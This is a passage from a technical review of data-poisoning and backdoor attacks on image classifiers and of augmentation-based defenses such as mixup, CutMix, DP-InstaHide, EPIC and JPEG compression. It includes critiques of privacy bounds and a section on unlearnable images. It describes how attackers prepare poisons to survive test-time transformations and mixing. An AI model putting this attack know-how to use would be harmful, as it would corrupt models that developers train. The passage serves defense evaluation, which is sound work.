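Researchers have also tested attackers who plan for a different defense, which transforms images at test time. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3 × 3 square in the bottom right corner of the poisoned images. Moving the square by two or three pixels in test images cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. This suggested a defense that needs no retraining. Before classifying an image, the user mirrors it, or shrinks it by a few pixels and adds a black border of random width on each side.

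The attacker's answer is to apply the same random changes to the poisoned images before training. Li and colleagues write the resulting training problem as

$$\min_{w} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{poisoned}}^{T(\cdot;\theta)} \,\cup\, \mathcal{D}_{\text{benign}}} \big[\mathcal{L}(C(x;w),\,y)\big]\Big],$$

where $C$ is the classifier with parameters $w$, $T$ is the transformation, and $\theta$ stands for its random settings, such as how many pixels to shrink by. This is expectation over transformation again, but the attacker doesn't have to optimize any pixels. It is enough to draw one random setting for each poisoned image and leave the averaging to the victim's training. The results for a ResNet-34 were:

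| Attack | Attacker's preparation | Untouched test images | Mirrored | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | none | 100% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| BadNets | random flips and shrinking | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint square | none | 100% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Faint square | random flips and shrinking | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Clean-label | none | 98.7% | 98.8% | 4.8% |
| Clean-label | random flips and shrinking | 96.4% | 97.3% | 98.7% |

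Mirroring never worked against the clean-label attack because the attack's trigger is symmetric. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), a follow-up to this work, reports the same exception. An attacker who expects flips can defeat this defense by choosing a symmetric trigger.

The attacker's preparation has limits. The attacker in the table allowed for shrinking by up to four pixels, and the success rate fell sharply when the user shrank test images by more than that. Preparing for more variation also requires more poisoned images. The clean-label attack poisoned fewer images than the other two, and its success on untouched images declined as the attacker allowed for more shrinking. So the user can gain something by going beyond the range the attacker expects, but this also distorts every image more.

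When Li and colleagues tested the prepared attacks, they transformed the clean training images as well as the poisoned ones, because the black borders could otherwise have become a trigger of their own. An attacker who only contributes images to a dataset can't transform the clean ones, which limits how far these figures apply to ordinary poisoning.

In the unprepared attacks, Li and colleagues cropped the training images at random before adding the square, so it was in exactly the same place every time. In practice, a poisoner alters the stored images and the victim crops and flips them afterwards, which moves and mirrors the trigger and teaches the network to recognize it in all those positions. A fixed patch would then probably still work if the image were mirrored at test time, with no extra effort from the attacker. Flips and crops in training may therefore strengthen a patch backdoor,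 even though they weaken an unprepared Witches' Brew attack.

Changes that leave the trigger in place did little even against the attacks not designed to withstand augmentation. Random noise with a standard deviation of 20 colour steps reduced accuracy on clean images to 36.4%, while BadNets still succeeded every time. Shifts in hue, contrast, brightness and saturation had almost no effect on any of the three attacks.

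### Can the victim keep the recipe secret?

One objection is that real attackers seldom know how the victim will train. Someone who leaves poisoned pictures on a website doesn't know which company will collect them or whether it uses mixup. The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues supports this objection, and the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) cites that benchmark when it describes robustness to the victim's training choices as an open problem for attackers.

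If the recipe really is secret, the results for the unaware attacker are the relevant ones, and the difference between the two columns shows how much secrecy lowers the attack's success rate. The reduction is 50 percentage points for four-way mixup, so a developer who uses that method is relying mostly on the attacker's ignorance. It is about 15 points for MaxUp and zero for CutMix, against which the unaware attack already succeeded 75% of the time.

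Attackers can also succeed with only approximate knowledge of the augmentation. Athalye and colleagues didn't know the true distribution of lighting, camera noise and printing errors that their turtle would meet, but optimizing over a rough guess was enough. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know the exact transformation, so they prepare for a set of common ones. A poisoner could do the same with the few popular mixing methods. Covering several at once would presumably make the poison less effective against each of them. The adaptive tests by Borgnia and colleagues don't measure how much less, because the attacker in each test prepares for a single known augmentation.

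Some poisons work even when the attacker knows nothing about the victim's augmentation. *MetaPoison* crafted its poisons on small networks trained with one fixed recipe and no augmentation. It then tested them on victims that used other learning rates and batch sizes, or added flips and crops, with 30 victim networks for each of ten target images. Flips and crops reduced the success rate somewhat, but not substantially, which surprised the researchers. In *Witches' Brew*, by contrast, unexpected flips and crops removed about two thirds of the attack's success. *MetaPoison* probably holds up better because it optimizes each poison over 24 networks at different stages of training and regularly restarts them, so the poison can't depend too closely on any one network. *Witches' Brew* usually relies on a single surrogate to save computation.

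The most realistic tests used Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trained a classifier on uploaded images without revealing the network or training method. *MetaPoison* uploaded CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of the images poisoned, and more than 15% of the resulting models gave the target the attacker's label. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a version of ImageNet with 0.1% of the images poisoned and a large perturbation budget of 32/255. The attacker's label was the top prediction in one of five runs and among the top five in all of them. These success rates are much lower than in the laboratory, so attacks are clearly less effective when the attacker doesn't know the training method. But an attacker who can poison many datasets may be content with one success in five or six. Google didn't disclose its augmentation, so it remains unclear whether these poisons overcame any mixing.

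## Does mixing with added noise give a guarantee?

Mixing images and adding random noise gives a mathematical guarantee, but it is too weak to rule out any realistic attack at noise levels that leave the images usable. The guarantee comes from *DP-InstaHide* (2021), in which Borgnia and colleagues average $k$ images with equal weights and add Laplace noise to every pixel.

### A privacy scheme that broke

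The method grew out of *InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020), a privacy scheme meant to let hospitals, for example, train a shared model without revealing their patients' data. It mixes each private image with another private image and a few public ones, then flips the sign of each pixel value at random.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues broke the scheme the same year in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020). From a public challenge of 5,000 encoded images made from 100 private ones, they recovered close copies of all 100 in under an hour. They first took the absolute value of every pixel, which made the sign flips irrelevant. They then used a neural network to identify which encodings shared a private image, and an optimizer to search for the originals that best fit each group. Mixing in more images made the attack easier, because many images averaged together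 look like plain noise, which is easy to filter out.

This was a failure of privacy and doesn't show that mixup fails against poisons. But InstaHide never had a rigorous guarantee, so Borgnia and colleagues replaced its sign flips with noise they could analyze.

### From privacy to a limit on poisoning

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the outcome of a random procedure $\mathcal{M}$. If the datasets $D$ and $D'$ differ in one example, then for every set $U$ of possible outcomes,

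$$P[\mathcal{M}(D) \in U] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[\mathcal{M}(D') \in U] + \delta.$$

In this section, $\varepsilon$ is the privacy parameter, not the perturbation budget. One example can change the probability of an outcome by up to about 10% when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and by a factor of up to 22,000 when $\varepsilon = 10$. The term $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions. In DP-InstaHide's theorem, $\delta$ is zero and the outcome is a set of noisy mixtures. The guarantee also holds for any network trained on those mixtures.

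Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a limit on poisoning. Let $C$ measure how far a trained model is from the attacker's goal, and let $J(D)$ be its average over the randomness of training. If the attacker changes $P$ examples and $\delta = 0$, then

$$J(D') \ge e^{-P\varepsilon} J(D) \;\; \text{for } C \ge 0, \qquad J(D') \ge e^{P\varepsilon} J(D) \;\; \text{for } C \le 0.$$

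The proof changes the examples one at a time, and each change can alter the average cost by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. For a targeted poison, we can set $C$ to $-1$ when the network gives the target the attacker's label and to 0 otherwise. The second inequality then becomes

$$\text{success rate with poisons} \;\le\; e^{P\varepsilon} \times \text{success rate without poisons}.$$

This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole training set and the distribution of the noise, but not the random values drawn. Suppose networks trained on clean data give the target the attacker's label 1% of the time. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an attacker with 100 poisons can raise that to at most 2.7%. With 500 poisons, the formula gives a bound of 148%, which doesn't limit the attacker because a probability can't exceed 100%.

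*DP-InstaHide* reprints the version for negative costs with a minus sign in the exponent. This must be a misprint, since the minus sign would mean that poisoning can only make the attack less likely to succeed.

Ma and colleagues also attacked two simple private learners. The attacks worked once they changed enough examples, but did less damage than the theorem allows. Private training may therefore protect better than the theorem guarantees.

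### The bound and its proof

DP-InstaHide draws $k$ different images at random from a dataset of $n$ and releases

$$z = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} x_j + \eta,$$

where each value in $\eta$ comes from a Laplace distribution with scale $\sigma$. It does this $T$ times. The theorem gives

$$\varepsilon = T \log\!\Big(1 - \frac{k}{n} + \frac{k}{n}\, e^{1/(k\sigma)}\Big) \;\le\; \frac{T}{k\sigma}.$$

(The paper takes the larger of this logarithm and a second one, but the second is never larger.)

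To see where the formula comes from, remove one image $x_0$ from the dataset and compare the mixtures before and after:

1. A mixture leaves out $x_0$ with probability $1 - k/n$. In that case, the removal changes nothing.
2. With probability $k/n$, the mixture contains $x_0$. Replace $x_0$ with another random image. If no two images are more than a distance of 1 apart, the average moves by at most $1/k$.
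3. Moving the center of Laplace noise by a distance $d$ changes the probability density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{d/\sigma}$. Here the factor is at most $e^{1/(k\sigma)}$.
4. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the expression inside the logarithm. The mixtures are independent, so their factors multiply and $T$ of the logarithms add up.

The sharper formula has the same form as a general result about random subsamples. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, 2018) shows that running a private procedure on $m$ of $n$ records changes its privacy parameter from $\varepsilon$ to $\log(1 + \frac{m}{n}(e^{\varepsilon}-1))$, and that the constants can't be improved in most of the cases it studies. Refining this argument is therefore unlikely to give a much smaller number for a single mixture.

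### What the formula gives for CIFAR-10

Borgnia and colleagues plot their bound with $n = T = 50{,}000$. With four-way mixing and a noise scale of 16/255, $1/(k\sigma)$ is 3.98 and each mixture contributes 0.0042 to $\varepsilon$, for a total of $\varepsilon \approx 211$.

With 500 poisons, the limit on the attack's success rate is $e^{105{,}000}$ times the accidental rate, so it rules out nothing. With a single poison, the factor is still $e^{211}$, and the other inequality guarantees only that the attack will fail about once in $10^{91}$ attempts.

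A useful guarantee would need far more noise. To keep 500 poisons from raising a 1% accidental rate above 50%, $\varepsilon$ must be at most $\log(50)/500$, or about 0.0078. That requires a noise scale of about 128, roughly 2,000 times 16/255.

The formula also casts doubt on the paper's main theoretical claim, that $k$-way mixing makes the guarantee at least $k$ times stronger than it is with noise alone. The values below are for $n = T = 50{,}000$.

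| Images per mixture | Looser bound, noise 16/255 | Sharper formula, noise 16/255 | Sharper formula, noise 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 797,000 | 256,000 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 398,000 | 5,470 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 199,000 | 211 | 0.101 |
| 16 | 49,800 | 27 | 0.100 |
| 64 | 12,500 | 18 | 0.100 |

The looser bound $T/(k\sigma)$ halves whenever $k$ doubles, and this is where the $k$-fold advantage comes from. In the sharper formula, the advantage disappears when the noise is large, which is the only case in which the guarantee says anything useful. For large $\sigma$, the formula tends to

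$$T \cdot \frac{k}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{k\sigma} = \frac{T}{n\sigma},$$

which is $1/\sigma$ when $T = n$, whatever $k$ is. As with dilution, averaging $k$ images reduces each one's influence on a mixture to $1/k$ but puts it into $k$ times as many mixtures.

A similar problem arises in private gradient training, which adds noise to the training steps rather than to the images. Bao, Pittaluga and colleagues (2023) point out in *DP-Mix* that ordinary mixup lets one image affect two terms of the gradient sum, so the trainer has to double the noise.

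At 16/255, wider mixing greatly reduces $\varepsilon$, but the comparison with noise alone is misleading. Adding noise once to each of the 50,000 images and releasing the results gives $\varepsilon = 1/\sigma$, about 16. The paper says that its theorem recovers this value at $k = 1$. With $T = n$, however, the theorem gives 256,000, because it must cover the case where the same image is drawn every time. For $T = n$, the sharper formula gives at least $1/\sigma$ at every mixture width.

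Part of the problem is that the theorem requires $\delta = 0$, so even extremely unlikely draws count in full. A standard theorem about combining many private releases gives a better bound if we accept a small $\delta$. With $\delta$ at one in 100,000, it reduces the 211 to about 5.4. This is a real improvement for privacy, but against 500 poisons the factor would still be $e^{2{,}700}$.

### Real images and real training

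These figures all assume that no two images are more than 1 apart in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute differences over all pixel values. (The theorem as worded allows a radius of 1, so two images could be 2 apart, but the proof requires a diameter of 1.) A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if they run from 0 to 1, a black image and a white one are 3,072 apart. Even a poison within a perturbation budget of 16/255 can differ from the original image by as much as 193. If we put the true maximum distance into the formula, $\varepsilon$ rises from 211 to about 610 million.

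Dividing every pixel value by 3,072 would satisfy the assumption, but noise with a scale of 16/255 would then be 193 times as large as the whole range from black to white, making every picture unrecognizable. To keep just one poison from raising a 1% accidental rate above 50% with four-way mixing, the noise scale would have to be about 1,100 times the black-to-white range.

Training also uses more than 50,000 mixtures. Mixup normally draws new ones in every epoch, and the Witches' Brew experiments in *DP-InstaHide* ran for 40 epochs. $T$ is therefore two million, which raises the figure of 211 to about 8,400, before any correction for the size of the images. The trainer could mix the images once and reuse the results, but the network would lose the variety that makes augmentation useful.

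The proof also leaves out the labels, and DP-InstaHide adds noise only to the images. If the removed image was the only truck in the dataset, anyone who saw a mixture labeled 0.25 truck would know that the image had been there. This matters less for clean-label poisons, but a full privacy guarantee has to cover the labels.

*DP-CDA* (Saha, Tonoy and Imtiaz, 2024) averages several images of the same class and adds Gaussian noise to both the images and the labels. Before averaging, it scales down the pixel values of any image where they are too large overall. Because of this scaling, its bound does not include the number of pixels, which appears explicitly in an earlier bound for noisy mixtures.

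A small network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 72% accuracy on ordinary test images with plain training, 62% with four-way mixing and no noise, and 23% with enough noise for $\varepsilon = 20$. (The paper's comparison with other methods gives 28% for the same $\varepsilon$.) Guessing would give 10%. A larger network might do better, but at $\varepsilon = 20$ the theorem still allows a single poisoned image to multiply the attacker's chances by up to 485 million, so it doesn't rule out an attack with one image.

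### What noise adds in practice

In experiments, moderate noise looks much more useful. Borgnia and colleagues added Laplace noise to several augmentations, with scales from 2/255 to 32/255, and attacked the resulting networks with an adaptive version of Witches' Brew. MaxUp with noise at 16/255 stopped the attack completely, while MaxUp alone let through 20% of the prepared attacks. At that scale, the noise changes a pixel value by 16 steps on average, which is also the most the attacker could change it.

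If this test again used 20 runs, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 17%. The improvement over MaxUp alone could then be due to chance (p = 0.11 by Fisher's exact test). It is also unclear whether the attacker accounted for the noise when crafting the poisons. An attacker can average over random noise just as over random crops, although perturbations that work under heavy noise may exceed the budget.

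Borgnia and colleagues prove their bound only for mixup, so it doesn't cover the method with the best result. The proof doesn't account for how MaxUp chooses among copies of an image. It wouldn't work for CutMix either, because it requires that one image move the mixture by at most $1/k$, and CutMix copies one image's pixels at full strength.

For mixup with noise, Borgnia and colleagues report that the theory predicts the success of the defense "surprisingly well". They compare the calculated $\varepsilon$ with the attack's measured success rate at several mixture widths and noise levels. Such agreement is weak evidence that the theorem explains why the defense works. Wider mixing and stronger noise both lower $\varepsilon$, but they should also lower the attack's success rate if they work by diluting the poisons or by making training differ from what the attacker simulated. The calculated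 values of $\varepsilon$ are also so large that the theorem is consistent with any success rate from practically zero to practically 100%.

At noise levels a developer could use, mixing with noise is an empirical defense, like mixup or MaxUp. The evidence for it is an experiment in which it stopped a particular attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

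## What does the protection cost, and how does it compare with other defenses?

Against targeted poisons, the kinds of input mixing that barely lower accuracy protect least, and the two that protect most lower it by 4.6 and 6.0 percentage points. CutMix offers a better tradeoff against patch backdoors, where it doesn't lower accuracy. Several defenses published since 2022 seem to stop more targeted poisons for the same loss of accuracy, but their evaluations rarely include an attacker who prepares for them.

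### Accuracy on clean images

Borgnia and colleagues claim "without an accuracy tradeoff" in the title of their 2020 paper, but their Witches' Brew experiments on CIFAR-10 only partly support that claim. The last two rows show a rival defense, training with noisy gradients.

| Victim's training | Clean accuracy | Change in points | Attack success, unaware attacker | Prepared attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
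| flips and crops only | 92.08% | | 90% | 90% |
| cutout | 91.64% | −0.44 | 60% | 81% |
| CutMix | 91.62% | −0.46 | 75% | 60% |
| mixup | 91.50% | −0.58 | 45% | 73% |
| four-way mixup | 87.45% | −4.63 | 5% | 55% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 86.05% | −6.03 | 5% | 20% |
| noisy gradients, level 0.01 | 91.33% | −0.75 | 77% | 86% |
| noisy gradients, level 0.05 | 81.62% | −10.46 | 1% | 40% |

Four-way mixup lowers accuracy by 4.6 points. This raises the error rate from 7.9% to 12.6%, so the network makes almost 60% more mistakes on ordinary images. With MaxUp it makes 76% more. The 2020 paper says that four-way mixing hurts accuracy, but it also says that the augmentations lose almost none, and its example is MaxUp, which loses the most. The wording in the 2021 abstract is more cautious: "only a small accuracy trade-off".

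The half-point accuracy losses from mixup, CutMix and cutout may be partly due to training these networks for only 40 epochs. In the 2021 backdoor experiments, which ran for 80 epochs, Borgnia and colleagues measured 94.3% accuracy without mixing, 94.4% with mixup and 95.1% with CutMix when the attacker had patched a tenth of one class. The attacks also differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it fits the usual experience that mixing improves accuracy if training lasts long enough.

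The 2020 abstract also reports that CutMix raised accuracy by nine points while weakening a backdoor. The baseline for that gain was a network the attacker had already damaged by patching every image of one class. If such a network classified the other nine classes correctly 94.3% of the time and got every unpatched image of the poisoned class wrong, its overall accuracy would be 84.9%, almost exactly what Borgnia and colleagues measured in 2021. CutMix therefore mostly restored a class the network had failed to learn. That is valuable, but a developer with clean data should expect a gain of at most about one point.

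### Noisy gradients and filters

When Borgnia and colleagues wrote their first paper, the main alternative defense was differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It caps the length of each training gradient and adds random noise, so a few poisoned images can't push the parameters far. Their version caps the gradient of a whole batch, because the ResNet-18 they used normalizes images in a batch together. It therefore lacks the privacy guarantee that comes from capping each image's gradient separately.

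Mixup looks better than DP-SGD at nearly equal accuracy. It let through 45% of the unprepared attacks at 91.50% accuracy, while DP-SGD at the lower noise level let through 77% at 91.33%. The gap against prepared attackers is smaller, 73% to 86%, and too uncertain to rely on with so few runs. At the higher noise level, DP-SGD stopped nearly all unprepared attacks but lowered accuracy by more than ten points. MaxUp with cutout was 4.4 points more accurate than that and let through 20% of prepared attacks, compared with 40% for DP-SGD. Four-way mixup was more accurate still but let through 55%.

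*DP-InstaHide* makes the gap look much wider by listing four-way mixup at 5% next to DP-SGD at 86.25%. The 5% is for an unaware attacker, but the 86.25% appears to be for a prepared one, since the 2020 paper gives DP-SGD 77% in the unaware case and 86% in the prepared case. A fair comparison would be 5% with 77% for an unaware attacker, or 55% with 86% for a prepared one. Four-way mixup would still have the lower accuracy in either case.

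Filters try to find the poisons instead. All three below use features from a trained network:

- *Spectral signatures* removes the images whose features correlate most strongly with the main direction in which the features vary.
- *Activation clustering* divides the features into clusters, on the assumption that poisons group together.
- *Deep k-NN* looks for images whose nearest neighbours in feature space mostly have a different label, and relabels or removes them.

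Borgnia and colleagues found that these filters did poorly. Witches' Brew still succeeded 95% of the time against spectral signatures, 90% against deep k-NN and 30% against activation clustering. When the attacker patched a tenth of one class, the backdoor succeeded 48.3% of the time against spectral signatures and 44.0% against activation clustering, about the same as the 45.6% with no defense. The two filters also reduced accuracy by 2.0 and 4.9 points, respectively. CutMix lowered the success rate to 7.0% and slightly raised accuracy, which is the strongest result for mixing in the whole comparison. These filters can't help if the attacker patches the entire class, because no clean images of that class remain.

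Filters do better in some other tests. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) used 100 sets of Witches' Brew poisons with a smaller perturbation budget (8/255) and trained for 200 epochs. Spectral signatures reduced the attack's success rate from 45% to 10%, and activation clustering reduced it to 11%. They lowered accuracy by 2.0 and 4.1 points, respectively. So the 95% in *DP-InstaHide* doesn't show that spectral signatures always fails against this attack.

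### Defenses published since 2022

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* introduced EPIC, a filter that works during training. It is based on the observation that only a few poisons make an attack succeed. In an attack on a network trained from scratch, about 8% of the 500 poisoned images were responsible for the success. During training, the gradients of these effective poisons move away from those of their own class and from one another. Every few epochs, EPIC therefore picks a set of representative images in each class, assigns every other image to the representative with the most similar gradient, and drops any representative with no images assigned to it.

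*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) keeps all the images and disturbs them. After five epochs, it computes for each image $x_i$ the largest perturbation that hardly changes the network's output $f$:

$$\epsilon_i = \arg\min_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \zeta} \; D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x_i+\epsilon)\,\|\,f(x_i)\big) - \lambda\|\epsilon\|_2.$$

The first term measures the change in the predicted probabilities, and the second rewards a larger perturbation. Training then adds this fixed perturbation, plus fresh random noise at every step. The method is a form of augmentation, and it assumes that poisons depend on precise pixel values while ordinary objects don't.

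The table compares these methods with mixing as defenses against Witches' Brew at a budget of 16/255. Each figure is based on 20 runs. The rows for mixing come from Borgnia and colleagues, the other 40-epoch rows from the EPIC paper, and the 80-epoch rows from the Friendly Noise paper. None of the attacks was adapted to the defense. *Adversarial poisoning* is a 2021 method that creates poisons during training and trains the network to resist them.

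| Epochs | Defense | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | none | 90% | 92.0–92.1% |
| 40 | mixup | 45% | 91.50% |
| 40 | four-way mixup | 5% | 87.45% |
| 40 | adversarial poisoning, medium setting | 10% | 90.58% |
| 40 | EPIC, mildest setting | 10% | 91.15% |
| 40 | EPIC, medium setting | 0% | 89.07% |
| 80 | none | 75% | 93.50% |
| 80 | EPIC, mildest setting | 0% | 90.04% |
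| 80 | Friendly Noise with random noise | 0% | 91.52% |
| 80 | uniform random noise only | 0% | 91.61% |

EPIC's mildest setting had nearly the same accuracy as mixup but let through two of 20 attacks, compared with nine of 20 for mixup (p = 0.03 by Fisher's exact test). EPIC's medium setting stopped about as many attacks as four-way mixup and kept 1.6 percentage points more accuracy. The EPIC and mixup results come from different papers, but the undefended networks match closely.

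More surprisingly, the last row shows that plain uniform noise of up to 32 colour steps did as well as the complete Friendly Noise method, without the optimization. Gaussian and two-valued noise at the same setting lowered accuracy by over four points, so the distribution of the noise matters. The paper's margins of error understate the uncertainty in results from 20 runs. For one success in 20, it gives ±1.06 points, but the usual standard error is 4.9 points.

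Mixing has one advantage over these defenses in that Borgnia and colleagues tested it against an attacker who had partly prepared for it. The EPIC paper discusses how an attacker might respond by making the poisons' gradients cluster, but leaves the more promising route to future work. The Friendly Noise paper argues that adapting is practically impossible because an image with $p$ pixels has $2^p$ possible patterns of two-valued noise. This argument is weak, because an attacker using expectation over transformation needs only a few random draws at each step.

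*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* also gives one of the few direct comparisons between mixing and later defenses. It includes a baseline labeled "Strong Augmentation", citing the 2020 paper by Borgnia and colleagues, in its tests against Sleeper Agent, the hidden-trigger backdoor for networks trained from scratch. This baseline reduced the attack's success rate only from 83.48% (±7.6 points) to 69.75% (±10.8 points), and the two ranges overlap. The success rate was 37.17% with spectral signatures, 23.93% with the mildest version of EPIC, and 21.52% with Friendly Noise. Augmentation lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, and the other three defenses lowered it by 1.6 to 2.0 points. The small drop with augmentation suggests that the baseline was ordinary mixup or CutMix and not one of the stronger settings.

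More recent papers mostly compare their defenses with other methods. *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cleans the training set with a generative model before training, and compares this with EPIC, Friendly Noise and JPEG compression. One version of PureGen moves each image through 150 small, noisy steps toward images that the model rates as more natural. JPEG, which needs the least computation of the three alternatives, stopped all 100 Witches' Brew attacks at a budget of 8/255 and reduced Narcissus's success rate from 43.95% to 1.78%, but lowered accuracy somewhat. With PureGen's step-by-step version, the attacks had similar success rates (1% and 1.39%), and accuracy fell by about two points in both tests. These results make it hard to recommend four-way mixup over JPEG, though the attackers hadn't prepared for compression.

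Defenses also tend to perform best in the papers that introduce them. The EPIC paper reports an attack success rate of 2.3% and an accuracy of 92.50% for its mildest setting. Bhat and colleagues tested EPIC in a nearly identical setup and measured 10% attack success and 85.14% accuracy.

Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*, replace PureGen's many steps with a single pass through a network that rebuilds each image from a limited set of learned pieces. They report attack success rates of 0% for Witches' Brew and 1.64% for Narcissus, with accuracies of 92.80% and 94.61%. Their figures for the rival defenses are identical to those in *PureGen*, so they don't provide a second test of JPEG or EPIC.

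*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) defends models that learn from a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones. Blurring the images and changing the learning rule cut the attack success rate from 90% to 1% but reduced clean accuracy. The defense adds mixup to recover some of that accuracy.

### Training time

Mixup and CutMix add almost nothing to training time, because blending or pasting images takes far less computation than running the network. MaxUp adds more, because the network has to process all four copies of an image before it computes gradients for one of them. If computing gradients takes about twice as long as producing an output, each MaxUp training step takes roughly twice as long as usual.

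Most rivals take longer. With 40 epochs on one graphics processor, *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* reports these times:

| Defense | Training time |
|---|---|
| none | 15 minutes |
| DP-SGD | 16 minutes |
| EPIC, mildest setting | 22 minutes |
| activation clustering | 31 minutes |
| spectral signatures | 40 minutes |
| adversarial poisoning, medium setting | 2 hours 2 minutes |
| deep k-NN | 2 hours 25 minutes |

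These timings depend heavily on the software and hardware. The Friendly Noise paper reports 37 minutes for its own method and 48 for EPIC, whereas Bhat and colleagues, using a different type of processor, measured 192 minutes for Friendly Noise and 61 for EPIC. In their test, ordinary training and training on JPEG images each took 61 minutes. PureGen took 77 or 131 minutes, depending on the version, but a developer can clean a dataset with it once and then train any number of models on that dataset.

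Longer training can also help the attacker. On the same poisoned datasets, the Witches' Brew attack succeeded 25% of the time after 40 epochs and 45% after 200. A developer who trains longer to recover the accuracy lost to mixing may lose some of the protection. Borgnia and colleagues tested mixing against this attack only at 40 epochs.

### What developers already use

Many developers already mix images just to improve accuracy. DeiT, a widely copied 2020 recipe for training vision transformers on ImageNet, combines mixup and CutMix with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions such as rotations and colour changes. The newer ResNet-50 recipe in PyTorch's image library also uses both mixing methods. An attack tested only against flips and crops may therefore look more dangerous than it would be against a model trained this way. This is clearest for attacks that use small patches,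 which CutMix handles well, and for attackers who haven't considered mixing.

These recipes are not a reliable defense against targeted poisons, though. They use ordinary two-image mixing, which still let through 45% to 75% of Witches' Brew attacks even when the attacker hadn't prepared for it, and they usually involve training for far more than 40 epochs. A published recipe is also easy for an attacker to copy. Borgnia and colleagues tested each augmentation separately and didn't include RandAugment, so their results don't show how much protection a complete recipe provides.

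### Larger datasets, transformers and text

Tests on CIFAR-10 probably understate how much defenses reduce accuracy. Bhat and colleagues repeated the Witches' Brew test on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Friendly Noise lowered accuracy by 22.5 points, to 42.74%, compared with a drop of 3.7 points on CIFAR-10. EPIC and JPEG each lowered accuracy by about five points and still let through 18% and 10% of the attacks, respectively, compared with 26% without a defense. The comparison did not include mixing. For full-size ImageNet, *DP-InstaHide* reports how often the attack succeeded against mixup but not how mixup affected accuracy.

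The newest backdoor defenses are still tested mainly on small images. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) runs its main tests on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic signs. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) adds Tiny-ImageNet. Both use convolutional networks, the type that includes ResNets. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) includes vision transformers and language models, but its defense repairs finished models by swapping parts between them, so it offers little guidance on augmentation during training.

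Research on vision transformers still lacks a simple comparison of DeiT-style models trained on poisoned data with and without their usual mixing. Results from ResNets may not carry over, because a transformer divides the image into fixed squares and relates them to one another, which could change how easily it learns a small patch or a faint pattern.

This evidence applies less directly to text, because two sentences can't be averaged the way mixup averages two photographs. The nearest equivalents are paraphrasing and back-translation, which translates a sentence into another language and back. Either would probably remove a trigger made of one odd word, since the new wording is unlikely to keep it. A trigger based on a sentence's topic or meaning should survive, because a good paraphrase preserves both. The image experiments don't measure how often these methods would remove either kind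 of trigger, or how much accuracy a language model would lose by training on paraphrases.

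## Can augmentation or compression make unlearnable images learnable again?

Heavy JPEG compression makes most of the older unlearnable images learnable again, and grayscale conversion works even better on a few of them. Mixup and CutMix mostly fail. In every result below, high accuracy means that the trainer has defeated the data owner's protection.

### How the noise becomes a shortcut

Huang and colleagues compute sample-wise error-minimizing noise for CIFAR-10 in a loop:

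1. Train a surrogate network for ten steps on the images with their current noise.
2. Freeze the surrogate and change each image's pixels in 20 small steps that lower the loss on the correct label, clipping the noise to the budget of 8/255 after each step.
3. Repeat until the surrogate gets fewer than 1% of the noisy images wrong.

The training in step 1 must be short, presumably so the noise lowers the loss before the surrogate learns to recognize trucks and deer. For class-wise noise, the same loop updates a single pattern per class, one image at a time, and a fifth of the dataset is enough to compute the patterns.

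According to Huang and colleagues, class-wise noise works because the same pattern always appears with the same label, so the network learns the pattern instead of the object. They saw no such link between sample-wise noise and the labels, so they attributed its effect to the low error alone.

Later experiments suggest that separately computed perturbations often share a pattern too. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, trained networks on several types of unlearnable images, then added randomly chosen training perturbations to clean test images. For error-minimizing noise and three other types, the networks mostly predicted the perturbation's label, whatever the image showed, and for one of these types they did so 99.5% of the time. The rate was only 18% for "robust" error-minimizing noise, a variant made to withstand adversarial training, so a simple link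 from noise to label doesn't explain every case.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, show why a network might prefer a faint pattern to a visible object. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve in each of two classes, with averages $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and the same spread $\sigma$. If the features are independent, the best classifier gives this one the weight

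$$w = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma^2}.$$

In an invented example, an object feature that differs by 10 between the classes, with a spread of 10, gets a weight of 0.1. A noise feature that differs by only 2, with a spread of 0.5, gets a weight of 8, which is 80 times as large. The noise gets more weight because, although faint, it varies much less than real trucks do. Clean test images don't contain the noise, so the classifier puts most of its weight on a feature that is unrelated to their class.

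In *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that a ResNet-18 trained on unlearnable images learned real image features for about three epochs. After that, training accuracy rose sharply and test accuracy fell. They also copied parts of a network trained on clean images into a new one and froze them before training it on unlearnable images. Copying the early layers gave higher test accuracy than copying the late ones, which suggests that the problem starts in the early layers.

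### Why mixing does little

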